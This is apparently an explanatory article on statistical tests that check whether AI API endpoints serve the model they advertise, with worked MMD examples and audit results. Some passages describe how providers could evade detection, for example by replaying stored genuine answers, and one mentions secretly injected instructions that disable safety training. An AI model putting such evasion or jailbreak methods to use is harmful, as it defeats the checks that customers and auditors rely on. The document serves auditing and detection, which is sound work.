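# Black-box statistical tests of whether two deployed AI models behave alike

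## What is being compared: two AI services and samples of their text

Black-box comparison of AI models uses statistical methods to decide, from the text that two services return, whether the models behind them behave alike. Most people who use a language model have no copy of it. They send a written request, called a prompt, to an endpoint, a network address run by the provider, and receive the model's reply, called a completion. The provider advertises a model name, which the customer cannot check directly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) framed the problem in a way that much later work has adopted. The tester collects completions from the endpoint and from a reference model, which is either a trusted copy or an earlier version of the same service, then runs a two-sample test to decide whether the two sets of completions could come from the same distribution.

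### How a model produces text

A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a number. Given a prompt, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, for example, have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. The software that runs the model turns the logits into probabilities, draws one token at random according to them, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it draws a token that marks the end. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that this process gives to all possible completions of a prompt at fixed settings.

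The most important of those settings is the temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, write the probability of token *i*, with logit *z*, at temperature *T* as

$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with logits of 2 and 1. At temperature 1, the token with the higher logit has a probability of 73%. This rises to 88% at temperature 0.5 and falls to 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability approaches 100%, and sampling becomes greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token.

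How spread out the probabilities are to begin with depends on the model's training. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) computes them exactly for a request to name a random whole number from 1 to 30. The base version of Google's small Gemma 3 4B model gives 17 a probability of about 3%, close to the 1 in 30 of a fair draw. The instruction-tuned version, which was trained further to follow requests, gives 17 a probability above 99.9% when its reply has to start with the word "Answer". Under that condition, twenty requests to the tuned version would almost certainly all return 17, while twenty to the base version would return varied numbers.

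One prompt can get different answers even without random drawing. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article by engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0, the setting that removes random drawing, produced 80 different completions. The differences came from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different sums. The order depends on how many requests the server processes together, so other customers' traffic affects the arithmetic. The prompt was about the physicist Richard Feynman, and all 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

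Such slips matter where two tokens are close to a tie. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which studied several kinds of graphics processor, found the effect at token probabilities from 0.2 to 0.8 and a negligible effect near 0 or 1. Ansari ran identical weights on two machines and found that greedy decoding gave different numbers in 8 of 125 settings. A single answer from each endpoint is therefore very weak evidence of whether the models match, because one model can give two different answers and unrelated models can give the same one.

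### Who can see what

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) sorts testing methods by the access they require. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's output text. Ordinary subscribers, companies that buy through a reseller, and outside auditors working without the provider's help all have this kind of access.

With grey-box access, the endpoint also returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next tokens. These carry far more information than the single sampled token, but they are often unavailable. The 2025 study of log-probability tracking used OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, and got log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%). Each reply with log-probabilities listed 5 to 20 tokens.

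White-box access means having a model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. The developer has them, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model such as Llama. An auditor may have different access to the two models being compared. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), the auditor runs a trusted copy of an open-weight model on their own hardware, where they can see every probability and draw as many samples as they need, while the suspect endpoint returns one completion per paid call. Nobody outside the developer can run a closed model this way, so the best available reference is usually the developer's own endpoint, and the auditor gets only text from both sides.

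Newer models give testers fewer controls. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* instructs developers to leave the temperature out of their requests, and OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude 5 Sonnet, according to its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a contributor quoted an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". A method that depends on temperature 0 or log-probabilities does not work on endpoints that don't support them.

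### Why anyone needs the comparison

Resellers are the clearest case. *KBF* (2026), a proposal for auditing them, cites the price gap between flagship and budget models as a motive for secretly substituting a cheaper model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from, and found that 187 academic papers had used them. They audited 24 endpoints from three of these services with a fingerprinting method, which matches a service's answers to those of known models, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match to another model supports a suspicion of substitution but does not prove it, or show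 that the operator meant to deceive.

Openly listed providers can also diverge from the original. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 served a different output distribution from the weights Meta released. Likely causes include quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer digits to save money, and incorrectly implemented decoding settings.

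In other cases the customer trusts the provider but worries about change over time. In three incidents during 2025, someone altered the standing instructions, or system prompt, of xAI's chatbot Grok, and xAI blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. The log-probability study polled 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers contacted during the study replied that they could not share details, and one of them, Nebius, added that it makes changes regularly. Nothing outside the providers confirms the 37 suspected changes, so they are best read as unexplained shifts.

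A buyer may also want two models to differ. A hospital that uses one model to draft a summary and another to check it would gain little if both failed on the same cases. If the second model were a reseller's relabelled copy of the first, the hospital would be paying for an independent check it wasn't getting.

### Four meanings of "alike"

These customers are asking different questions, and the answers can differ for the same pair of models. In one example from Gao and colleagues, the pair is Llama 3 8B Instruct and a copy that they trained further (fine-tuned) in small steps on 1,000 samples of computer code.

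A model and a copy of it fine-tuned on code do not have the same output distribution. Even after a single pass through the training data (42 steps), a test using continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs, which have nothing to do with code, picked out the copy more than half the time. Tests that use log-probabilities are stricter still, and Chauvin and Le Merrer's group could detect a single step of fine-tuning with them. Honest services can therefore fail a test of exact equality. *API-TAIL* (2026) starts from the observation that honest providers serve the same model in many legitimate ways, and *AgentProv* (2026) found that text-based tests falsely flagged honest providers whose system prompts differed. A tester samples the whole service, including the instructions and software that the provider has added around the weights.

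Whether a difference is small enough to ignore depends on the tolerance margin, the largest difference that the tester declares in advance to be unimportant. A copy 42 small steps from the original might fall within the margin set by a customer who wants a usable chatbot, but outside the margin set by a researcher reproducing an experiment. To show that a difference lies below the margin, the tester needs an equivalence test. Unlike the usual test, which assumes there is no difference until the data show one, an equivalence test assumes the difference is at least as large as the margin until the data show otherwise.

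Gao and colleagues made the copy from the original's weights, so one model descends from the other. Similar text alone is a poor guide to descent. In the same study, the test told almost every pair of different models apart every time, but it caught the difference between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, even though neither is a fine-tuned copy of the other, since they have different numbers of weights. Lineage tests look for evidence of descent that survives further training. Zhu and colleagues draw the same contrast between fingerprints, which are designed to stay stable under fine-tuning, and audits, which should detect it. A good fingerprint should therefore match Llama to its copy, and a good equality test should find a difference between them.

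The two models probably make most of the same mistakes, since the copy's small amount of extra training is unlikely to have replaced much of what the original had learned. The samples of Wikipedia text can't establish this. Someone has to ask both models questions with known answers and compare which ones each gets wrong. An equality test would be a poor guide for the hospital seeking a second opinion, because it would correctly report that the models differ even if the copy repeats the original's errors.

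### A test on forty answers

A small example shows the reasoning behind nearly all of these tests. Suppose a tester asks endpoints A and B for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 20 times each, with a new conversation every time. The tester decides beforehand to count how often the answer is 42. Endpoint A gives that answer 16 times and endpoint B 8 times. These counts are invented but realistic, since in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), one model gave 42 in 78% of 200 such requests.

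The null hypothesis is the statement that a test tries to reject, in this case that A and B have the same output distribution. If it is true, the labels "A" and "B" on the answers carry no information. The tester can therefore write the 40 answers, 24 of which are 42, on cards, shuffle them, deal 20 to each side, and record the difference in the number of 42s. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference arises from chance alone. This is called a permutation test.

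There are about 138 billion ways to deal the cards. A computer would normally try a few thousand at random, but the numbers here are small enough for an exact count. A difference of 8 or more, in either direction, occurs in 2.2% of the deals. This share is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the two models are the same, which would also depend on how plausible a substitution was before the test.

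Testers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, so the test wrongly reports a difference in no more than 5 of 100 comparisons between identical endpoints. At that threshold, it would flag one or two of 31 faithful services by chance alone. The 11 services that Gao and colleagues flagged are therefore worth taking seriously as a group, but a result near the threshold is weaker evidence against any one provider.

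If B had returned 42 in 13 of its answers, the difference from A's 16 would be 3, the p-value would be 0.48, and the tester could not reject the null hypothesis. This would not show that the endpoints are the same, because the test might have too little power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. If A's true rate of answering 42 is 80% and B's is 40%, a test with 20 answers from each endpoint detects the difference about 65% of the time. If B's true rate is 65%, power drops to about 11%, and raising it to 60% takes around 100 answers from each endpoint.

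The prompt matters as much as the number of answers. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) asked six models 100 times each for a number from 1 to 10, and 7 was the most common answer from every model. Two unrelated models could both return 7 almost every time, and shuffling the labels would not reveal a difference. Asking for a number up to 100 separates models better, but two model families can still have the same most common answer.

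The quantity that the tester counts also matters. If A's remaining answers were all 37 and B's were all 73, a count of 42s would miss the difference. Whole paragraphs are harder to compare, because two completions are rarely identical and there may be nothing to count. Gao and colleagues keep the shuffling but replace the count with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance computed from how similar the texts are within each set and between the two sets.

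## Testing whether two models produce the same distribution of text

To compare paragraphs instead of numbers, a tester needs a way to pool the answers to many prompts and a measure of how much two sets of texts differ. Model Equality Testing, which Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024, provides both. Later proposals often use it as a baseline, so several groups have measured its strengths and weaknesses.

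### What the null hypothesis covers

The tester starts by choosing a set of *m* prompts that resemble the intended use, and a probability π(x) for each prompt *x*. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, every prompt in a set is equally likely. The tester also fixes the temperature and a maximum length of *L* tokens. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model gives completion *y* to prompt *x*, and Q(y | x) the same probability for the endpoint. Drawing a prompt at random and then sampling one completion produces a prompt-completion pair. Its probability is π(x)P(y | x) on the reference side and π(x)Q(y | x) on the endpoint's side. The test compares these two joint distributions, over prompts and completions together:

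$$H_0:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)=\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for every pair}$$

$$H_1:\ \pi(x)P(y\mid x)\neq\pi(x)Q(y\mid x)\ \text{ for at least one pair}$$

The prompt probabilities are the same for both models, so under the null hypothesis they answer every prompt in the set with the same probabilities. The hypothesis doesn't cover prompts outside the set, other temperatures, or text after the *L*-th token.

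With 25 prompts, completions of up to 50 tokens and Llama 3's vocabulary, there are more than 10^256 possible prompt-completion pairs. A typical test uses 250 samples from each model, far too few to estimate the probability of every pair separately. The problem is manageable only because just a few tokens usually have a substantial probability at each position.

### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function that takes two samples and returns a score for how similar they are. Gao and colleagues set the score to zero whenever the prompts differ, so that only answers to the same prompt count. Write *z* and *z′* for two prompt-completion pairs and *k* for the kernel. The maximum mean discrepancy is then

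$$\mathrm{MMD}=\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim P}[k(z,z')]+\mathbb{E}_{z,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P,\,z'\sim Q}[k(z,z')]$$

where the symbol 𝔼 means the average over random draws, and P and Q here stand for the joint distributions. The first term is the average similarity of two samples from the reference model, the second is the same for the endpoint, and the third is the average similarity across the two sides. If the distributions are equal, all three averages are equal and the total is zero. If texts from the same side resemble each other more than texts from opposite sides do, the total is positive.

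The formula is a squared distance. Each kernel corresponds to a list of features, which are numbers that describe a sample, and the kernel's score is the product of two such lists, multiplied entry by entry and summed. The MMD is the squared distance between the average list for P and the average list for Q. Multiplying out the square gives the three terms above, so the tester never has to write down the lists, which may have billions of entries. (Many authors reserve the name MMD for the square root.)

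When the prompts are equally likely, the overall distance is proportional to the average of the per-prompt distances. If an endpoint deviates on only one of 25 prompts, the overall distance is therefore 1/25 of what it would be if the endpoint deviated equally on all of them.

In practice the tester has *N* samples from each side, *z*₁ to *z*_N from the reference model and *w*₁ to *w*_N from the endpoint, and replaces the averages with sums over the samples:

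$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{i\neq j}k(z_i,z_j)+\sum_{i\neq j}k(w_i,w_j)\Big]-\frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}k(z_i,w_j)$$

The first two sums leave out comparisons of a sample with itself, which would always get the top score and make each side look more uniform than it is. As a result, the estimate can fall slightly below zero, although the true distance can't.

To turn the estimate into a p-value, the tester needs to know how large it gets when the two models have the same distribution. In the simulation method, the tester draws two fresh sets of samples from the reference model, computes the MMD between them, and repeats this many times (1,000 in the main experiments). The p-value is the share of these results that are at least as large as the observed one. This takes many reference samples, which is practical for someone who runs the weights on their own hardware.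 The alternative, the permutation method, is the card shuffle from the example with forty answers, with the MMD in place of the count. It requires no extra samples, so it also suits a comparison of two paid endpoints. It can have less power, but Gao and colleagues found similar power when they repeated some of their experiments with permutations on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

Either way, the test needs only samples from both models. *DiFR* (2025), a study of how to verify a provider's computations, contrasts this with the rank-based test of Zhu and colleagues, which also needs the reference model's logits.

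### Three kernels for text

Gao and colleagues compared three main kernels. The one-hot kernel equals 1 for two identical completions and 0 for two different ones. With this kernel, the MMD for a single prompt is the sum, over all completions, of the squared difference between the two endpoints' probabilities. If endpoints A and B both return 42 in 60% of their answers, and in the other 40% A returns 37 and B returns 73, the MMD is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

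The one-hot MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Kernels with this guarantee are called universal, and with enough samples they reveal any difference between the distributions. *AgentProv* uses exact matching to compare which tools a model picks from short lists, where the same choices recur. Paragraphs rarely repeat, however, and if twenty completions of a prompt are all different, every one-hot score between them is 0 and so is the estimate, whichever models wrote them.

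For each string that occurs in both completions, the all-substrings kernel multiplies the number of times it occurs in one by the number of times it occurs in the other, then adds up the products. For "aba" and "ab", the string "a" contributes 2, "b" contributes 1 and "ab" contributes 1, for a total of 4 before any scaling. This kernel is also universal, but it takes so long to compute that Gao and colleagues cut their trials for it from 100 to 20.

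The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If a completion is shorter than the maximum length, a special padding token fills the remaining positions. The name comes from the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ.

Unlike the other two, the Hamming kernel is not universal. It captures only how often each token appears at each position, so two models with the same frequencies have a distance of zero even if they combine the tokens differently. Suppose a prompt asks for a capital city and its country, and each word is one token. One model is always right, answering "Paris France" half the time and "Rome Italy" the other half. A second model is always wrong, answering "Paris Italy" and "Rome France" equally often. Two answers from the same model match in both positions half the time and in neither otherwise, an average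 of one match. Two answers from different models always match in exactly one position. The average number of matches is the same within each model as between them, so the Hamming MMD is zero.

Real changes to a model seldom balance out this neatly. Quantization, for example, tends to make particular tokens slightly more or less common at particular positions, and counting partial matches reveals this with few samples. Ten completions from each side give 190 pairs for one prompt, 45 within each side and 100 across. The one-hot kernel scores nearly all of those pairs 0, while the Hamming kernel gives each pair its own count of matching tokens, from 0 to 50. The disadvantage of the Hamming kernel is that it depends on alignment. One extra word near the start of a completion shifts every later token by a position and removes most of the matches after it. None of the three kernels compares meanings,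 which requires text embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes to represent what a text means.

### A test worked by hand

Suppose each letter is a token and, for a single prompt, the reference model returns "abc", "abd" and "abc", while the endpoint returns "abe", "afe" and "afe". The kernel of two strings is the number of positions where they match, divided by their length, 3.

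Within the reference set, "abc" and "abd" match in two positions out of three, and this pairing occurs twice. The two copies of "abc" match completely. The average is (2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 3 = 7/9. The endpoint's set has the same structure, with "abe" matching each "afe" in two positions, so its average is also 7/9. Across the sets, each reference text matches "abe" in two positions and each "afe" in one, which gives an average of (2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 4/9. The statistic is

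$$\frac{7}{9}+\frac{7}{9}-2\cdot\frac{4}{9}=\frac{2}{3}$$

There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six texts carry the label "reference". The original labelling gives 2/3, and so does swapping the labels of the two sets. The next-highest value is 8/27, or about 0.30, which comes from exchanging "abd" with "abe". All the other labellings give between −0.26 and 0.11. Two of the 20 labellings reach the observed value, so p = 0.1, and the tester can't reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

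No set of answers could have changed that result. Swapping the two models' labels always gives the same test statistic, so with three samples per model, the smallest possible p-value is 2 out of 20 labellings, or 0.1. With four samples per model there are 70 labellings, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

The same six texts show what partial matches add. The one-hot kernel gives a statistic of 2/3 too, because one of the three pairs in each set is identical and no text appears in both sets. But exchanging "abd" with "abe" keeps both identical pairs together, so four labellings reach 2/3 and the p-value is 0.2. The Hamming kernel treats the final "e" that "abe" shares with "afe" as evidence that they belong in the same set.

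### Simulations with known differences

To measure the test's power, Gao and colleagues altered models themselves, so they knew which comparisons should lead to a rejection. Each prompt gave a model 100 characters from a Wikipedia article in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian and asked it to continue the paragraph. For each set of 25 prompts, they drew 250 completions from each model, an average of ten per prompt, at temperature 1 and with at most 50 tokens each. They tested at the 0.05 level, repeated the sampling and test 100 times, and took the share of rejections as the power. They did this for ten different prompt sets.

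The five reference models were Mistral 7B and four Llama models, three of them Llama 3 or 3.1, all with weights stored at the full 32 bits per number. The altered versions used 16, 8 or 4 bits, or added a watermark, a slight bias in the choice of tokens that lets a provider recognize its own text later. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across these changes, more than any of the alternatives at that sample size, including two classical tests that compare the counts of whole completions. When Gao and colleagues lengthened the completions from 1 token to 50, the power of the classical tests collapsed, while the Hamming test lost much less.

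The results vary widely between models, which the median does not show. The table below includes three more small models, and its last column gives the false alarm rate when the reference model is compared with itself.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit | 8-bit | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
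| Llama 3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
| OLMo 7B | 47% | 99% | 36% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 75% | 63% | 24% | 6% |

The test rejects an 8-bit copy of Gemma 2 9B no more often than it rejects the original, and an 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B is nearly as hard to detect. A tester learns very little from a failure to reject with these two models, but a lot with a 70B model.

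The choice of prompts matters just as much. In one comparison of an 8-bit copy with its original, power was 100% with only French or only Spanish Wikipedia prompts, about 25% with only German or only Russian, and 11% with only English. Open-ended tasks were not consistently harder than constrained ones such as coding, although Gao and colleagues had thought they might be. The one-hot kernel had lower power than the Hamming kernel on every task. Against the 4-bit copy, its power was 5% with the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. The gap was smaller on coding prompts (77% compared with 100%), presumably because short pieces of code repeat more often than prose does.

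Gao and colleagues tried a kernel that tolerates shifted text, but it was weaker. It uses the Levenshtein distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Its power against the 4-bit copy of Llama 3 8B was 15%. The kernel is e raised to minus the distance, so two texts 30 edits apart score practically zero. This makes it close to exact matching, which probably explains its low power.

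The Hamming test was weakest against 16-bit weights. With enough samples, other two-sample tests reached full power against this change, while the Hamming test improved only slowly. The two versions seem to differ in ways that barely affect the frequencies at each position, and the Hamming test is not guaranteed to detect such differences. Many users would not mind the change, since 16 bits is a commonly accepted precision for running a model.

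Fine-tuning was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on code and another on 1,000 Wikipedia samples. The test detected the Wikipedia copy earlier and more often, as one would expect, since the test prompts came from the same kind of text. Because the test also detected the code copy on Wikipedia text, they suggest that it will be hard to edit a model's behavior in one area without affecting others.

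Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, and many endpoints return only finished text, so a tester comparing two different models has to compare characters. Completions are then up to about 1,000 characters long instead of 50 tokens, and the alphabet has about 155,000 Unicode characters. This lowered the test's power. For Llama 3 8B, power fell from 100% to 62% against the watermark, from 93% to 38% against the 4-bit copy, and from 79% to 30% against the 8-bit copy. Part of the reason may be that replacing a word with a longer one shifts every character after it. Raising the number of samples from 10 to 50 per prompt restored power to between 96% and 100%.

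Full model swaps remained easy to detect even at the character level, except within the Llama family, where the result depended on which model was the reference. For the two sizes of Llama 3.1, the detection rate was 75% with the 8B model as the reference and 53% with the roles reversed.

A tester with a small budget can increase a test's statistical power without many more paid calls. Gao and colleagues found that using more prompts, with ten samples for each, increased power. Drawing more samples from the reference model alone, up to 10,000 compared with 250 from the endpoint, increased it slightly.

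### The audit of summer 2024

In July and August 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine companies, which served four Llama models. They compared characters and used three sets of prompts: the Wikipedia task, 20 programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark, and 20 requests from UltraChat, a collection of chatbot dialogues. Completions for the HumanEval and UltraChat prompts could be up to 250 tokens long.

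The researchers did not want to accuse a provider merely for using 16-bit weights, so their null hypothesis was that the endpoint matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version of Meta's weights. They ran one test against each version and rejected the null hypothesis only if both p-values were below the threshold. If the endpoint serves one of these versions, the test against that version wrongly rejects no more often than the threshold allows, and requiring the other test to reject as well cannot make false alarms more common. The researchers set the threshold at 0.01 and divided it by three to allow for the three sets of prompts. They repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions rejected.

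The 11 flagged endpoints were all four from Amazon, all four from Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Some verdicts were close. Amazon's Llama 3 70B endpoint failed with rejections in 58% of repetitions, while Replicate's passed with 48%.

Each of these precautions reduced the test's power. Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on altered copies of the models, and the test detected the 4-bit copies every time. It detected the 8-bit copies of the two 70B models in 92% and 100% of trials, but detected the 8-bit copy of Llama 3.1 8B in only 12% and that of Llama 3 8B in none. It detected watermarks in 6% to 50% of trials. A provider that served Llama 3 8B at 8 bits would have passed the audit, so the 20 endpoints that passed were not necessarily serving the original weights.

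Auditing the most expensive endpoint, Azure's Llama 3 70B, cost $0.14 for the Wikipedia prompts, $0.83 for the programming problems and $0.93 for the dialogues. Auditing the cheapest endpoint cost less than $0.02 for all three together.

Because the statistic estimates a distance, Gao and colleagues could also measure how far each endpoint was from the original. The distance between Perplexity's Llama 3 8B and the reference weights was 0.03, the same as the distance between Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. A large distance shows that something has changed but not what, so this result does not establish that Perplexity had substituted another model. In the published samples, Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, and several began with nearly the same publication details for a book. A lower temperature could produce this pattern, and in the simulations the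 test detected a wrong temperature in 97% to 100% of trials.

A detected difference also does not show that the answers are worse. On the programming problems, where automatic checks decide whether the code works, Gao and colleagues compared the distance between two versions of a model with the difference in their accuracy. The distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap (R² = 0.392). Endpoints that differed from the reference were sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flagged Fireworks endpoint solved 68% of the problems and the 32-bit reference 67%, while the flagged Groq endpoint solved 26%. The 16-bit reference, which the audit also accepted as legitimate, solved only 39%. Some pairs had a large distance but almost no accuracy gap because both versions got nearly everything wrong in different ways. For example, Perplexity's endpoint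 returned faulty code, and the 4-bit copy returned nonsense.

Percy Liang, one of the audit's three authors, co-founded Together AI, and all four of Together's endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection, describe the work as done in Liang's Stanford role, and state that no provider saw the results before publication. They also released their code and about a million completions, so others can rerun the tests. The reference samples depended on a guess about how providers format prompts. The standard format for Llama 3.1 includes the current date, but the providers' reported token counts did not fit it, so Gao and colleagues used the older Llama 3 format. By October 2024 Together had switched to the format with the date. Anyscale withdrew its endpoints in August 2024, and the audit's results are no guide to what any of these companies serves today.

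### What later studies found about its power

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, reran the Hamming test on quantized models, using 25 Wikipedia prompts and 50-token completions. For smaller models, its power stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the rate at which it would reject by chance. They then simulated a provider that sends only some requests to an 8-bit copy of a 70B model. The test detects this substitution well when the copy answers every request, but its power fell to about 5% when the copy answered a fifth of them.

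Zhu and colleagues used fewer paid calls, 100 in total, with ten answers to each of ten prompts, at temperature 0.5 and up to 30 tokens. They varied the share of requests that went to an altered model from none to all and averaged the power over those shares, so a score near 1 means that the test detects even occasional substitution. The Hamming test scored between 0.21 and 0.63 against 4-bit copies of three small models and between 0.04 and 0.16 against 8-bit copies. It scored much higher, 0.75 to 0.82, when the provider had secretly added instructions meant to disable the model's safety training. Such instructions change the wording of nearly every answer, far more than 8-bit rounding, which changes very little.

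The same study found two sources of false alarms. The test rejected identical weights on a different type of graphics processor in 8% to 14% of trials, when the threshold should have allowed 5%. It also rejected Hugging Face's endpoint for Mistral 7B every time. The service left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences between the programs that run models can produce false results. Zhang and colleagues, who studied resellers, conclude that a rejection shows that an endpoint does not reproduce the official service on the measured dimension, but does not identify the cause or the model behind the endpoint.

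Model Equality Testing is expensive for monitoring a service over time, and it is insensitive to small changes. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, adding noise or deleting weights. They scored each method by the probability that it gives a higher statistic to an altered model than to an unaltered one, where 0.5 is chance. Model Equality Testing scored 0.67, while comparing accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions scored 0.88. Model Equality Testing reliably detected deleted weights only when half of them were gone. Running it hourly would cost about $146 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, against $332 for the algebra questions.

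A follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues in 2026 ran the test at temperature 0, which made it cheaper. On a wider set of altered models, the test reached 0.88 at $67 a year but only 0.61 at $2.20 a year. Their own method, which relies on border prompts, reached 0.9 at the lower price.

*API-TAIL*, from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, which was promoting a competing method, reports the harshest result. It required every test to tolerate the settings that honest providers use, including different temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. With a threshold high enough to tolerate these settings and a budget of 200 requests, the Hamming test never detected a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. In a second check, closer to the original design, with ten answers per prompt at temperature 1, the test still never detected a provider that sent a quarter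 of requests to another model. These failures are due as much to the requirement as to the test. Gao and colleagues had already lost power by accepting two versions of the weights as legitimate, and TokenRhythm's second check accepted 11 configurations.

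## How kernels and text embeddings decide which differences count

A two-sample test can find only the differences that affect its kernel's scores, so the choice of kernel determines which models count as alike. Suppose a tester asks three endpoints for the capital of France. The first always answers "Paris.", the second "The answer is Paris." and the third "The answer is Lyon."

The Hamming kernel, applied to characters, scores two answers by the fraction of positions where they match. With a maximum length of 20 characters, "Paris." and "The answer is Paris." score 0 because they differ at every position. The two longer answers share their first 14 characters, so they score 14/20, or 0.7. Every answer scores 1 against itself. The MMD between the two correct endpoints is therefore 1 + 1 − 2 × 0 = 2. Between the second endpoint and the one that names the wrong city, it is only 1 + 1 − 2 ×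 0.7 = 0.6, so the test measures the wrong endpoint as the closer match.

The table gives the MMD under four kernels. The largest possible value is 2, and 0 means that the kernel cannot separate the endpoints.

| Kernel | "Paris." and "The answer is Paris." | "The answer is Paris." and "The answer is Lyon." |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 2 | 2 |
| Matching characters by position | 2 | 0.6 |
| Similarity of text embeddings | probably small | probably small |
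| Both right or both wrong | 0 | 2 |

The embedding row has no exact numbers because they depend on the embedding model. Many models would place all three answers close together, since each is a short reply that names a French city. The last row uses an automatic check of the answer. Gao and colleagues point out that a test with such a kernel rejects when two endpoints differ in accuracy but may miss other differences entirely. *AgentProv* applies a similar idea to tool use. Two samples score 1 if they come from the same prompt template and show the same choice of tool, regardless of the wording around that choice.

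Which differences count depends on how the model is used. A program that looks up the reply in a list of cities would work with "Paris" but fail on "The answer is Paris.", while a student would not care about the extra words.

### What a universal kernel guarantees

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) is the standard account of the MMD test. It considers functions that assign a number to every text, and the kernel determines which functions are permitted. The distance is the largest gap between the two sides' average values that any permitted function can produce. (The formula used so far gives the square of this distance.) The function that produces the largest gap is called the witness function. Up to a scaling factor, its value for a text is the text's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the endpoint's sample. If the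 test rejects, a tester can read the answers with the highest and lowest values to see what changed.

A kernel is characteristic if the distance it defines between two distributions is zero only when they are equal. Universal kernels, whose functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, are characteristic. So is the Gaussian kernel, which compares lists of numbers. A polynomial kernel of degree two is not characteristic, because its distance depends only on each distribution's mean and covariance. It cannot separate two distributions that match in both but differ in how often they produce extreme values.

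With a characteristic kernel, the test's power against any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. Gretton and colleagues show that no test can guarantee high power against every difference at a fixed sample size. Their construction is easy to adapt to endpoints. Suppose a provider asks the genuine model a question 100 times, stores the answers, and then replies to customers with a stored answer picked at random. A customer who asks the question ten times has about a 63% chance of receiving ten different stored answers. In that case, the answers are indistinguishable from ten fresh samples of the genuine model, so no kernel could detect the substitution. Storing more answers would make it even harder to detect.

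A universal kernel can also have low power in practice, as the one-hot kernel did against 4-bit copies. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, describe a trade-off between sensitivity and breadth. A narrow measure quickly detects the change it was built for but may miss others, while a broad one covers more kinds of change with less power against each.

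### The MMD on text embeddings

To compare meanings, a tester first passes every answer through an embedding model, which returns a list of numbers of fixed length. The tester then scores each pair of answers to the same prompt with a Gaussian kernel:

$$k(u,v)=\exp\left(-\frac{\|u-v\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

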